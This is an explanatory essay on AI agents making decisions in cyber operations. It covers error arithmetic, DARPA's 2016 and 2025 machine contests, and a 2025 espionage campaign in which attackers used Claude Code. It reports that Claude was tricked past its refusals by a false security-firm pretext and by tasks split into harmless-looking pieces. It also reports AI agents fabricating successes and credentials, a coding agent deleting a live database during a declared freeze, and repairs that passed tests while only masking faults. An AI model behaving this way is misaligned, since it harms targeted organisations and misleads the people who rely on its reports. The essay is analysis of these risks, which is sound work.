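# Autonomous AI decisions in cyber operations and the mistakes they make at scale

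## What is handed to the machine, and how its mistakes add up

A cyber operation is an attempt to break into computer systems or to keep somebody else from breaking in. People used to make most of the choices in such an operation and left software to carry them out, but AI agents now make a growing share of those choices. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, that uses software tools in a loop. It takes a step, reads the result and uses it to pick the next step. A person still sets the aim, such as testing a bank's defences or keeping intruders out of a hospital's network. The agent makes the tactical decisions along the way, such as which computer to try next, whether an odd login is an attack, and which account to block.

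Shortages of staff and time both push organisations to hand decisions to machines. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortfall of security staff at close to four million. Some decisions also cannot wait for a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a machine that is already sending data to an intruder. The data may well be gone before a request for approval arrives.

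### The stages of attack and defence

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides an intrusion into seven stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about possible targets and decides which deserve attention. The attacker then scans the target's machines to learn which services are running, and has to decide how widely to scan, since every probe risks notice. In vulnerability discovery, the attacker looks for weaknesses and judges whether a suspected one is real. Exploitation means using a weakness to get in, and the attacker chooses which one to try and when to give up on it. Post-exploitation covers everything done from the first captured machine, above all moving to other machines and more powerful accounts, and each new machine requires another decision. The last two stages are persistence, in which the attacker leaves a way back in,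 and exfiltration, in which the attacker decides what data is worth taking and removes it.

Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the security holes. The testers go through much the same stages with permission, but they may act only on a list of systems called the scope.

Defence starts with detection, which means deciding whether an event is an attack. Triage sorts the alarms by urgency. Response limits the damage, for instance by blocking an account or isolating a machine from the network. Remediation repairs the weakness, and the defender has to decide whether a repair is safe to install on a system in use. Defenders also do threat hunting, the search for intruders who have set off no alarm, and forensic work to find out what happened and why.

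Researchers have studied these decisions very unevenly. Shahriar and colleagues count 52 papers on agents that discover vulnerabilities and 50 on agents that exploit them, but only two on persistence and three on exfiltration. On the defensive side, 27 papers cover detection and six cover response. The most studied stages are those where the agent quickly learns whether it was right. Researchers know much less about how often agents make mistakes when they quarantine machines, which is where a mistake does the most harm.

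### Degrees of delegation

The debate about autonomous weapons uses much of the same vocabulary for sharing decisions with a machine. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the machine continues unless the person watching intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody can watch and intervene in time.

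Ghanem divides security work into five levels of autonomy. At the first, a person does everything. At the second, the machine advises and the person acts. At the third, the machine prepares an action and executes it once a person approves. At the fourth, the machine acts alone within limits that a named person has set beforehand, and a supervisor can veto or halt it. At the fifth, people learn of its actions afterwards or not at all. Other authors divide the scale differently. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), for instance, adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The number of levels matters less than the difference between approving each action and only being able to stop one. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" arise because some people use the term for the first and others for the second.

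Research on attack and research on defence have taken opposite approaches to how much authority to give AI systems. In a revised survey of 274 papers, Shahriar and colleagues sorted 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems by the authority their designers gave them.

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems (of 47) | Defensive systems (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend only | 0 | 5 |
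| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

83% of the offensive systems run at the highest level, compared with 14% of the defensive ones. The classification is rough in places. For example, the survey counts five defensive systems at level 3, but elsewhere it describes one of them as a study of how AI fails in threat-intelligence tasks. Still, the gap is so wide that it would remain even if many systems were reclassified.

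Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap less to ability than to the risks that designers will accept. A defensive agent works on a network that people are using, and quarantining the wrong machine stops their work. Offensive research agents often run in closed test environments, where a mistake harms nobody and an approval step only slows the experiment. The figures describe research systems, so they are limited evidence of what companies or criminals run. Still, a criminal who does not care about bystanders has as little reason to require approval as these researchers do.

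Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day from a machine that is usually right stops checking them. Ghanem argues that auditing a sample of well-bounded actions would catch more errors than approving every one.

### Five kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the agent judges something harmless to be malicious, or reports a weakness or success that isn't real. A false negative is a real attack or weakness that it misses. The lecturer of UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* reminds students that either error is easy to eliminate alone. A detector can avoid all false negatives by flagging everything, or all false positives by flagging nothing, but keeping both low together is hard. The errors also affect different people. When a defensive agent acts on a false alarm, an employee cannot log in; when it misses an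 attack, the intruder goes on working. An attacker's false positive mostly wastes the attacker's own time.

A fabricated result is a finding or success that the model reports but that did not occur. It can look just like a false positive, but it has a different origin. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs, distinguishes misreading or dropping an observation from asserting something the agent never observed. Fabrication should be easier to catch because there is no evidence behind it, but someone has to ask for the evidence. While working for the attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's model Claude reported successes it had not had.

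Target misidentification means acting on a system outside the operation's scope after mistaking it for one inside. The harm falls on a third party who has not agreed to the operation and may not know it is under way.

The remaining error is disproportionate action, which does more harm than the problem warrants. An agent can make this error even when it has judged the situation correctly, for example by shutting down a whole department's network because one laptop has a virus. Ghanem recounts a 2025 case in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although its operators had declared a freeze on changes. The mistake was expensive and embarrassing, and it could have been ruinous if the data had not been restored from a snapshot.

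In the policy that Scharre quotes, the US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for both damage to the wrong target and excessive damage around the right one. For cyber operations it is better to separate the two because they have different remedies. An accurate list of systems prevents misidentification but does nothing against overreaction. A detector's published accuracy covers only false positives and false negatives, not how an agent will act after it reaches a decision.

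### Counting errors

If each decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, *N* decisions will produce *N* × *p* errors on average. An analyst who blocks 20 accounts a day and is wrong once in a thousand times makes a mistake about every 50 working days. An agent with the same error rate that blocks 20,000 accounts a day makes about 20 mistakes daily.

If errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of at least one error in *N* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance of error in each decision. At one error in a thousand, that chance is about 10% for a hundred decisions, 63% for a thousand, and above 99% for five thousand.

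The same formula works in an attacker's favour. If each organisation has a 1% chance of being breached by an automated attack, 300 attacks give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. An offensive agent can therefore fail nearly every time and still be dangerous. A defensive agent has less room for error, because each of its mistakes affects a system that somebody needs.

In many tasks, each step depends on the one before. If each of *k* steps fails with probability *e* and a single failure makes the whole task fail, the task succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. A 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, 67% if each has a 98% chance, and 36% if each has a 95% chance.

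By the same formula, a chain has a 50% chance of success at 34 steps if each step is 98% accurate, and at 69 steps if each is 99% accurate. Halving the error rate about doubles the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that gains that look trivial on a single step matter a great deal over a long task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time. If an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%.

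The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant along the chain, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 19 models, which had to work through simulated business software in chains of up to twenty dependent subtasks. From the success rates on single subtasks, the formula predicted that 41% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74% did. Part of the difference arose because the marking did not check every intermediate step. Wan and colleagues think the rest arose because a model that copes with the early part of a task tends to cope with the later part too.

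The 67% above is therefore a baseline, not a forecast. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, also treats the formula as a baseline. It adds that where the formula fails, runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, rather than decline more gently, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

Repairing failed steps affects the overall success rate more than anything else. If the agent notices every failed step and gets one further try, as good as the first, a step that worked 98% of the time now works 99.96% of the time, and the chain of twenty steps succeeds in 99% of cases. This gain comes from adaptability, the ability to change plan when a step fails, and it depends entirely on the agent noticing the failure. In the 219 failed runs that Wan and colleagues examined most closely, the agents asked for clarification or reported that they were stuck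 only seven times, and otherwise submitted an answer. In 169 of the runs, the agent had left the software in the right state and got only its final answer wrong, although nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated environments. An operator who sees only the agent's report can therefore be misled about work that was done correctly.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

For a defender, the most important number is often the base rate, which is the share of examined activity that is part of an attack. It doesn't depend on the detector, and on most networks it is very low.

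If a network records a million events a day and 100 are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of malicious events will flag 99 of them and miss one. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, it will raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is just under 1%.

In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave precision at about 1%. Raising precision to 50% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in ten thousand, a hundredth of the detector's current rate.

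Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument using the example of a small computer installation with a million records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve that rate, and worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

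If an agent is allowed to act on what it flags, it will block 9,999 harmless things a day without slowing down. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that responding to every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Filtering out obviously benign cases first makes the detector more precise. If one in ten of the remaining cases is malicious, the same detector's precision rises to 92%. A claim that an agent is "99% accurate" therefore means very little without the base rate of malicious cases where it will be used.

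A second detector helps for the same reason. If the 10,098 alarms go to another detector with the same error rates, about 98 real attacks and 100 false alarms come through, which raises precision from 1% to nearly 50%. This works only if the second detector's mistakes are independent of the first's. If it is the same model with the same instructions, it may well flag the same 9,999 harmless events again, making the alarms look confirmed when they are no more likely to be real.

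### Errors that come together

Correlated errors are mistakes that many agents make together because they share a model, an instruction or information. Copies of one model have the same blind spots. Agents given the same wrong list of addresses will all act on the same systems outside their authorized scope, and a false warning about a harmless program will make every defensive agent that reads it block the program at once.

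Correlated errors tend to happen together, though their expected number is still *N* × *p*. If a thousand agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on a given day, and they err independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes wrong and practically no chance that a hundred do. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all thousand fail together on one day in a thousand, on average, and none fail on the other days. The independence formula then overstates how often something goes wrong and badly understates how many agents can fail at once. Because most days pass without any error, a long clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

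Ghanem gives an exact correction to the independence assumption for two checks in a row. The chance that a flaw slips past both the builder of a program and its checker is the product of their separate error rates plus the covariance, which measures how far they go wrong on the same cases. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each has a separate 50% chance of erring on a hard case and never errs on an easy one. Each then has an error rate of 5%. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would fail in 0.25% of cases, but they actually both fail in 2.5%, ten times as many.

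Buying models from different companies prevents fewer shared mistakes than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the questions may have leaked into the training data. Neither study tested decisions about blocking accounts, and Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that models which build, defend and test software fail together, but it is more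 prudent to assume that they do.

### The time until someone stops it

The harm from a repeated error is proportional to the rate of wrong actions multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice and stop them. Scharre argues that a weapon's potential for damage likewise depends on how dangerous its task is, how fast it works and how long a person needs to correct it. He adds that identical systems probably share any flaw, so the damage has to be estimated for all of them together.

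If the detector with 9,999 false alarms a day blocks whatever it flags, it makes about seven wrong blocks a minute. A supervisor who checks every half hour will find about 200 new ones each time. Requiring a person to approve each action limits the rate to what that person can read. A supervisor on the loop doesn't change the rate and can only shorten the time that the errors continue, which helps little if the machine finishes before the supervisor understands what is on the screen.

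The stock market offers a simple example that did not involve AI. On August 1, 2012, the order-routing software of the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small customer orders and, because of a faulty installation, sent millions of orders to the market. In 45 minutes, it made over four million trades, according to the order of the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. It could have prevented this before the market opened. The SEC noted when it announced its charges that automated emails had already pointed to the error, but Knight had not designed them as alarms and did not act on them.

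AI agents' logs also contain warnings of this sort that go unheeded. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way into the run and was discovered much later. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Most of the tasks were question answering rather than security work, and another AI model annotated the runs. The sample also excludes runs in which an agent caught its error in time, so the figures cannot show how often agents overlook warnings in general. They do show that a warning in the log only helps if something reads it and can halt the run.

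Wang and colleagues use the log of one agent from an earlier experiment as an illustration. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed. Resetting the agent would not have changed the name back. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs.

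## DARPA's machine contests of 2016 and 2025

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has twice held contests in which machines made every tactical decision alone. The scores show what those decisions gained and lost. Contest organisers have to set the penalty for a wrong block or a bad repair before play begins, whereas on a live network nobody knows beforehand how much harm such a mistake will do. Contestants build their machines to suit the penalties.

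### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Seven machines competed for nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Their builders could not reach them during play. The machines relied on program analysis and on decision rules their builders had written, and had no language models.

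Each machine looked after its own copies of the same small network services, all of which had weaknesses that the organisers had planted. In each of 96 rounds it could replace a service with a repaired version, and it could attack the same service on its rivals' computers. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. For each service in each round, a machine earned

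score = availability × security × evaluation × 100.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for how many of the organisers' tests the service still passed and one for how much extra time and memory it used. The first 5% of overhead did not reduce the score. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine broke into through that service. A perfect round was therefore worth 400 points.

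The designers multiplied the factors because they wanted a machine to do well at all of them. For example, a service that does nothing is perfectly secure, but it earned zero under this formula.

A machine also scored zero on a service for one round when it installed a repair. The organisers held back each new version for that round so that rivals could download it and look for remaining holes, and they counted the service as unavailable. They wanted to discourage constant replacement and to imitate the cost of downtime in a real business. Because the scoring factors were multiplied together, a machine that was breaking into all six rivals through the same service gave up 400 points by repairing it, instead of the 200 it would have given up without those attacks.

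### Whether to install a repair

Suppose a machine finds a weakness in one of its services with ten rounds left. It has a repair ready but no working attack on its rivals. If it leaves the weakness open and nobody exploits it, the service earns 200 points a round, or 2,000 in all. If a rival breaks in every round, the service earns 1,000. With a flawless repair, the service earns nothing in the first round and 200 in each of the other nine, for a total of 1,800 whatever the rivals do. Repairing is therefore better than leaving the weakness open for all ten rounds only if the chance of attack is above 20%.

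If the repair also has a one-in-ten risk of breaking the service, and the machine never detects the failure, the repair is worth 1,620 points on average and is justified only when the chance of attack exceeds 38%. If the machine detects the failure after one round and restores the original, it loses another round making the switch but saves the last seven, and the threshold drops to 26%.

The machine can also wait and install the repair only after a rival has broken in. With a flawless repair, the totals are:

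| Choice | No successful attack | Attack succeeds from the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the weakness open | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Repair at once | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Repair after the first successful attack | 2,000 | 1,700 |

Waiting gains 200 points if no attack comes and loses 100 if one does, so it is the better choice unless the chance of attack is above two thirds. If the repair has a one-in-ten chance of permanently breaking the service, the threshold rises to 83%.

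In the final, rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 services. Price and colleagues conclude that machines would have scored higher by waiting for an attack before repairing a service, and that several teams lost points by repairing services that nobody broke into. Their advice assumes that a machine can tell when a rival has broken in. If the machine takes eight rounds to notice, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of attack is below 20%.

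It also assumes that a break-in does little harm. Under the organisers' rules, a successful attack lost the defender 100 points a round and left no lasting damage. If the first successful attack had lost the defender 1,000 points, as the theft of a customer database might, repairing at once would have been the better policy whenever the chance of attack was above 17%. An average service in the final had a 24% chance of attack, so it would have been worth repairing immediately.

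### How the machines chose

The Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure won the $2 million first prize with a machine called Mayhem. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, by the company's head, Brumley (2018), describes how Mayhem handled repairs. Mayhem first generated tests that captured how the original program behaved. It then made several repaired versions, some with general hardening and some with a fix for a specific weakness, and ran the tests on each to measure the repair's effect on speed, memory and function. If a repair added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it inferred that someone was attacking.

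Other teams used cruder rules. Price and colleagues describe one machine that replaced a service only after a break-in, which was close to the best policy, but never changed it again, even when the organisers' feedback showed that the repair had reduced availability to zero. At the last minute, the team had removed the code for responding to such feedback. Another machine replaced all but three of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them, and restored the original when availability dropped. It sometimes removed good repairs when availability had dropped because a different service was overusing the processor they shared.

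A repair could also harm working services. Computerworld reported that Rubeus, the machine from the defence company Raytheon, installed a repair that apparently used so much processor time that it slowed the other services on its server.

Computerworld found that Mayhem was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds. TechBeacon describes a crash and a late recovery, while fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, an analysis of DARPA's score files, attributes the outage to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. The scores suggest that the problems may have begun earlier. Mayhem built its entire lead over a hypothetical machine that did nothing in the first 38 rounds. It did not outscore that machine in any of the remaining 58, and its lead shrank by about 400 points.

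It won anyway, with 270,042 points. By the same analysis, the do-nothing machine would have earned 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. Five of the seven finalists did worse. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, since some attacks that failed against repaired services might have worked on unrepaired ones. *House Rules* does not give a comparable figure, but its account of needless replacements supports the same conclusion.

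*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), which cites a similar simulation by one of the competitors, concludes that reducing security to a single number can encourage poor security. The blogger instead thought the result showed how hard the task was. The arithmetic above mostly supports the 2019 survey. Because a machine lost so few points for being broken into and so many for making repairs, an idle machine would have scored well even against better opponents.

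The runner-up, Xandra, came first in security, ahead of the winner, and second in availability, but only fourth in breaking into rivals, according to Nguyen-Tuong (2018), in *Xandra*.

Attacking, by contrast, carried no risk of a penalty, and a machine could launch up to ten attacks per round on each rival service. A few teams therefore attacked even when they had no working attack, and one had its machine guess secret values at random. One guess was correct, but at least twice the machine replaced a working attack with a random one and stopped scoring.

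### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. Systems had to find and repair weaknesses in real open-source programs, and they no longer attacked their rivals. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, explains that each system worked separately on software that the organisers supplied. The systems could now use commercial language models, but as in the first contest, teams could not intervene after the start. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one approach to automated repair, points out that any single failure could therefore stop a system permanently.

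Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final, though their team includes organisers and contestants. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours in August 2025, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. They received 53 tasks, 48 of which counted towards the score. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. The organisers had planted 63 weaknesses, mostly based on old ones but newly written so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

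A system could submit four kinds of work. A repair earned up to six points, the most for any single item. A proof of a weakness, meaning an input that makes the program misbehave, earned up to two, and a correct verdict on someone else's report of a weakness earned up to one. Linking a proof, a repair and a report that concerned the same weakness could earn another seven. Most submissions lost half their value by the deadline.

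DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) sets out the price of errors. The organisers multiplied each system's points on a task by

1 − (1 − *r*)^4,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate, close to what the previous section called precision. The fourth power makes the rule lenient at first. A system that is right 90% of the time loses a hundredth of one percent, and one that is right half the time loses about 6%. At one in four it loses 32%.

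This left room for guessing. Suppose a system has made five correct submissions on a task, worth 20 points together. Five wrong ones would lower its score by 1.25 points, while a single correct repair could add six. Five guesses at a repair would therefore raise its score on average even if each had only about a one-in-twenty chance of being right. The penalty grows with the number of wrong guesses, to almost four points for ten and more than six for fifteen.

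Only 20 of the 63 repairs that counted for the company Theori's system were correct, mainly because it had submitted bursts of bad ones on one or two tasks. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty for incorrect repairs and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. Without the penalty, Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. Across all seven systems, 99 of the 202 counted repairs were correct, with rates ranging from 23% to 100%. The system with the perfect record submitted only 11 repairs, and it ran test inputs through each repaired program for five minutes before submission.

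The scoring penalized wrong links more heavily than wrong repairs. A bundle with one incorrect pairing lost as many points as a correct bundle would have gained, so most teams linked only what their systems had produced together, and 91 of 99 bundles were correct. This is some evidence that machines, or at least their builders, become careful when mistakes carry a visible penalty.

### What the systems found

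Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted weaknesses (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. Repairs took 45 minutes on average. DARPA also announced 18 real weaknesses that nobody had planted, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such weaknesses and 12 repairs.

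DARPA advertised a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each successful proof, repair, verdict or bundle, based on a total of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Those figures imply about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct or not, after removing duplicates. Duplicates probably explain much of the difference, since one system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single weakness. At 590 submissions, the cost is about $600 each, four times the advertised figure, though that may still be cheap compared with a human expert.

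As in 2016, breakdowns lost teams more points than bad judgement did. Team Atlanta, a group led from Georgia Tech, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped scoring partway through, most likely because a task on the network program Wireshark filled their disks. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory. Team Atlanta's system also had a fault, silently failing on every task from one Java project. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had not broken down.

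Automatic scoring checks would have missed a more worrying kind of error. Zhang and colleagues gave two standard repair agents the planted weaknesses together with working proofs, ran the resulting repairs through automatic tests, and had two experts read those that passed. Of the 53 repairs by Anthropic's Claude Code that passed, 20 were wrong, as were 26 of 57 by the other agent. Some merely suppressed the crash. One stopped an endless loop with an arbitrary limit instead of removing its cause, and another made an image program produce the wrong colours along edges. The study used a Claude model from February 2025, so the rates are no guide to current models, but they show how much a "verified" repair depends on who wrote the tests and what they forgot to test.

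### What each contest charged for

| Event | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A repair breaks the program | Low or zero score while it stays installed | No points, but no accuracy penalty |
| A repair slows the program | Deduction beyond 5% | No deduction |
| A weakness stays open | Half the points in rounds when a rival exploits it | No points gained |
| An attack or proof fails | No deduction | Lower accuracy multiplier |
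| A repair fixes nothing | One round's points, and more if a rival breaks in | Lower accuracy multiplier |
| Outsiders suffer harm | No deduction | No deduction |

The two sets of rules suit different jobs. In 2016 a machine installed its own repairs on a running service and was penalized if they caused problems. In 2025 it submitted them as proposed changes, as a programmer would, and DARPA reasoned that in ordinary software projects it is normal for a change to fail its tests and for the programmer to try again. That reasoning is fair as long as somebody runs the tests before the change is installed. An agent that installs its own repairs needs the 2016 penalties, including the one for slowing the service down.

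The 2025 rules accounted for one burden on other people by using an accuracy multiplier to penalize false reports, which waste the time of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In 2016, the rules sometimes rewarded collateral damage. One team added endless loops to its attacks, which tied up the victim's processor after the break-in and could slow down services that the team had not attacked.

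Neither contest had any real bystanders. The organisers supplied every target, so no machine could mistake a stranger's computer for a rival's, and no customer lost data when a service failed. The contests therefore provide much evidence about bad repairs but none about target misidentification. On the day of the 2016 final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked in an article whether the contest needed a safety protocol. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* (2016) includes the article in its press coverage.

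### The 2025 systems since the final

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software and set aside another $1.4 million to apply them to important programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the end of that scheme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 weaknesses in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Theori now sells its system under the name Xint. Trail of Bits has kept its own system, Buttercup, mostly for open-source work, and built a new one for its work with the US health department examining medical devices.

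The teams had to change the systems for this work because a maintainer needs a report that a person can read, not just the correctly formatted data that a scoring program needs. Zhang and colleagues note that running costs are another obstacle, since the contest systems ran on clusters of cloud machines with hundreds of dollars to spend on each task, and a volunteer may have one computer and no budget.

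Companies that run power, water and other infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them when its researcher Tyler Nighswander spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Some did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted the help but could not get permission. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said his conversations with such firms focus on the systems' ability to check their own repairs. These firms often struggle to test a repair on their customised equipment, and sometimes cannot install one.

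## An espionage campaign run largely by Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and warning targets, and in November it published an account of the case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, its name for a group working for the Chinese state. Unlike the machines in DARPA's contests, which attacked only targets supplied by the organisers, Claude Code was used against real organisations without their consent.

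The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that there were no more than four, and that the intruders obtained sensitive data in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims, but told the newspaper that the intruders had not breached any part of the US government. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis by Anthropic staff, adds that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organizations.

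Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing defences. They also split the job into small pieces that each looked harmless. Claude's first mistake was therefore a false negative, because it took an attack for an authorised test. That mistake led to everything else Claude did in the campaign, which harmed the organisations under attack.

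### Who decided at each phase

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a web summary of its report, Anthropic says that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. The full report divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude decided | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
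| 2. Reconnaissance | What to examine, and which systems looked valuable | Whether the findings justified going further |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Which weaknesses were real and how to use them | Whether to break in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Which stolen logins opened which systems, and where to go next | Whether to use the logins, above all on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | What to extract, and how valuable it was as intelligence | Which data to take in the end |
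| 6. Keeping records | What to document | What to do next, including, it seems, passing the access to other teams |

The operators were involved between phases but mostly not during them. This would be level 2 on the scale that Shahriar and colleagues used, one level below most of the offensive research systems in their survey.

Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the human operator divided the work. In the first, Claude spends one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spends two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude works in a company's database for two to six hours, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes reviewing the result.

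The approvals came late in both examples. In the first, Claude had already tested the weakness on the target's live system before the operator was asked for a decision. In the second, if Anthropic lists the steps in the order they happened, Claude had created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the data before anyone reviewed its work. Refusing at that point would have changed what the group kept, but the victim would still have had an intruder in its database.

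At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally put the rate at thousands per second in its web summary and corrected it a day later. It takes the speed of the requests as proof that the model was working by itself rather than answering an operator's questions one at a time. It also notes that far more data went into the model than text came out, as one would expect if Claude was sifting stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person.

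Nobody types several requests a second, so software must have been issuing them. That speed doesn't show that the software was making decisions, because an ordinary network scanner works as fast without making any. The peak may also have been short, since 5,000 requests at three a second take less than half an hour.

### What Claude got wrong

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might also report getting into an internal system when it hadn't.

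These mistakes are of different kinds. Claiming a break-in that never happened is fabrication. Presenting public information as secret is closer to a false positive, because the information exists but Claude misjudged its value. A password that doesn't work could be either kind, since Claude may have invented it or found a real one that was out of date. Anthropic describes such passwords as not working in its full report but as hallucinated in its web summary, so it isn't clear which kind was common.

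The operator can identify a bad password with a single login attempt, but somebody has to know the subject, or at least check, to recognise that a "secret" document has been on a public website for years.

Anthropic reports no attack on an organisation that the operators hadn't chosen. People picked the targets, so Claude had less chance to misidentify one than if it had drawn up the list. Apart from the initial false negative, then, the errors in Anthropic's account mostly hurt the attackers, and the harm to victims came from what Claude did correctly.

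### Why false successes slow the attacker down

When Claude reports that it has captured an administrator's account, the operator cannot tell from the wording whether the report is true. Approving the next phase based on a false report wastes hours of work, and every later step that relies on the report also fails. Anthropic says the group therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully.

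The rarity of real successes makes the problem worse, for the same reason that rare attacks make a detector's alarms unreliable. If four of the 30 attacks succeeded and Claude reported all four correctly, but it also claimed success in one in ten of the 26 failures, the operators would have received between six and seven reports of success on average, about 40% of them false. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, as Anthropic has published no such figure.

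Checking also limits how much one person can supervise. At the midpoints of the ranges in Anthropic's first example, Claude works for 150 minutes and the operator reviews the result for six, so one operator could keep about 26 such jobs going at once. If the operator distrusts the results and spends an hour on each review, that falls to three or four. A faster model would not let the operator finish more jobs, because each one would still need an hour of review.

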